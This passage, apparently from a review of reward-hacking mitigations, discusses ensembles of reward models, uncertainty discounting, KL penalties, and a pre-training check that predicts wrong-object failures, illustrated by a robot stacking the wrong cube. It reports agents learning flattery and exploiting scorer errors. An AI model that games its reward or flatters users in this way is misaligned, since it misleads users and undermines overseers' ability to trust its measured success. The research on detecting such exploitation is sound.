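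Ackermann and colleagues cite three earlier papers in which training with ensembles improved results. In the title of one, Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" this kind of exploitation. The scorers in an ensemble may all make the same mistake, especially if they learn from the same ratings. If users reward flattery, every scorer will give it a high score, and their agreement will make that score look reliable.

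*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also lowers the score when its three simulated raters disagree. But pessimism can steer the agent away from a good action only because it is new.

### Keeping the policy close

A stronger KL penalty, a lower weight on the learned score or a shorter training run keeps the agent nearer to behaviour that people have rated. These changes limit the damage but usually also reduce the improvement. In the flattery example, the share of flattering responses doubled even with the strongest penalty in the table. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed the growth.

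Keeping a model close to the stored data in one stage of training may worsen exploitation in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on stored data exploited the scorer's errors more when they later learned from new responses.

### Separate checks

The score that the agent maximises can't show whether the agent is exploiting the scorer's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking for this with human judgements that weren't used in training, and with tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. These checks work better when they target a particular failure, because a rise in overall success can hide that failure.

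Luo and colleagues also developed a check to run before training. A person or simulator labels a few hundred of the initial policy's attempts as successes, wrong-object failures or other failures. Training will probably make wrong-object failures more common if their average score is higher than that of the attempts they could replace. This prediction was correct in all nine of the studies, and the researchers made it before training in seven of them.

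In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The check predicted trouble for one of three arrangements. After training, the robot stacked the wrong cube 69 per cent of the time in that arrangement, up from 20 per cent, and stopped doing so in the other two. The check took 120 to 512 attempts per study, while a single training run took 5,040, but someone has to know which failure to look for.
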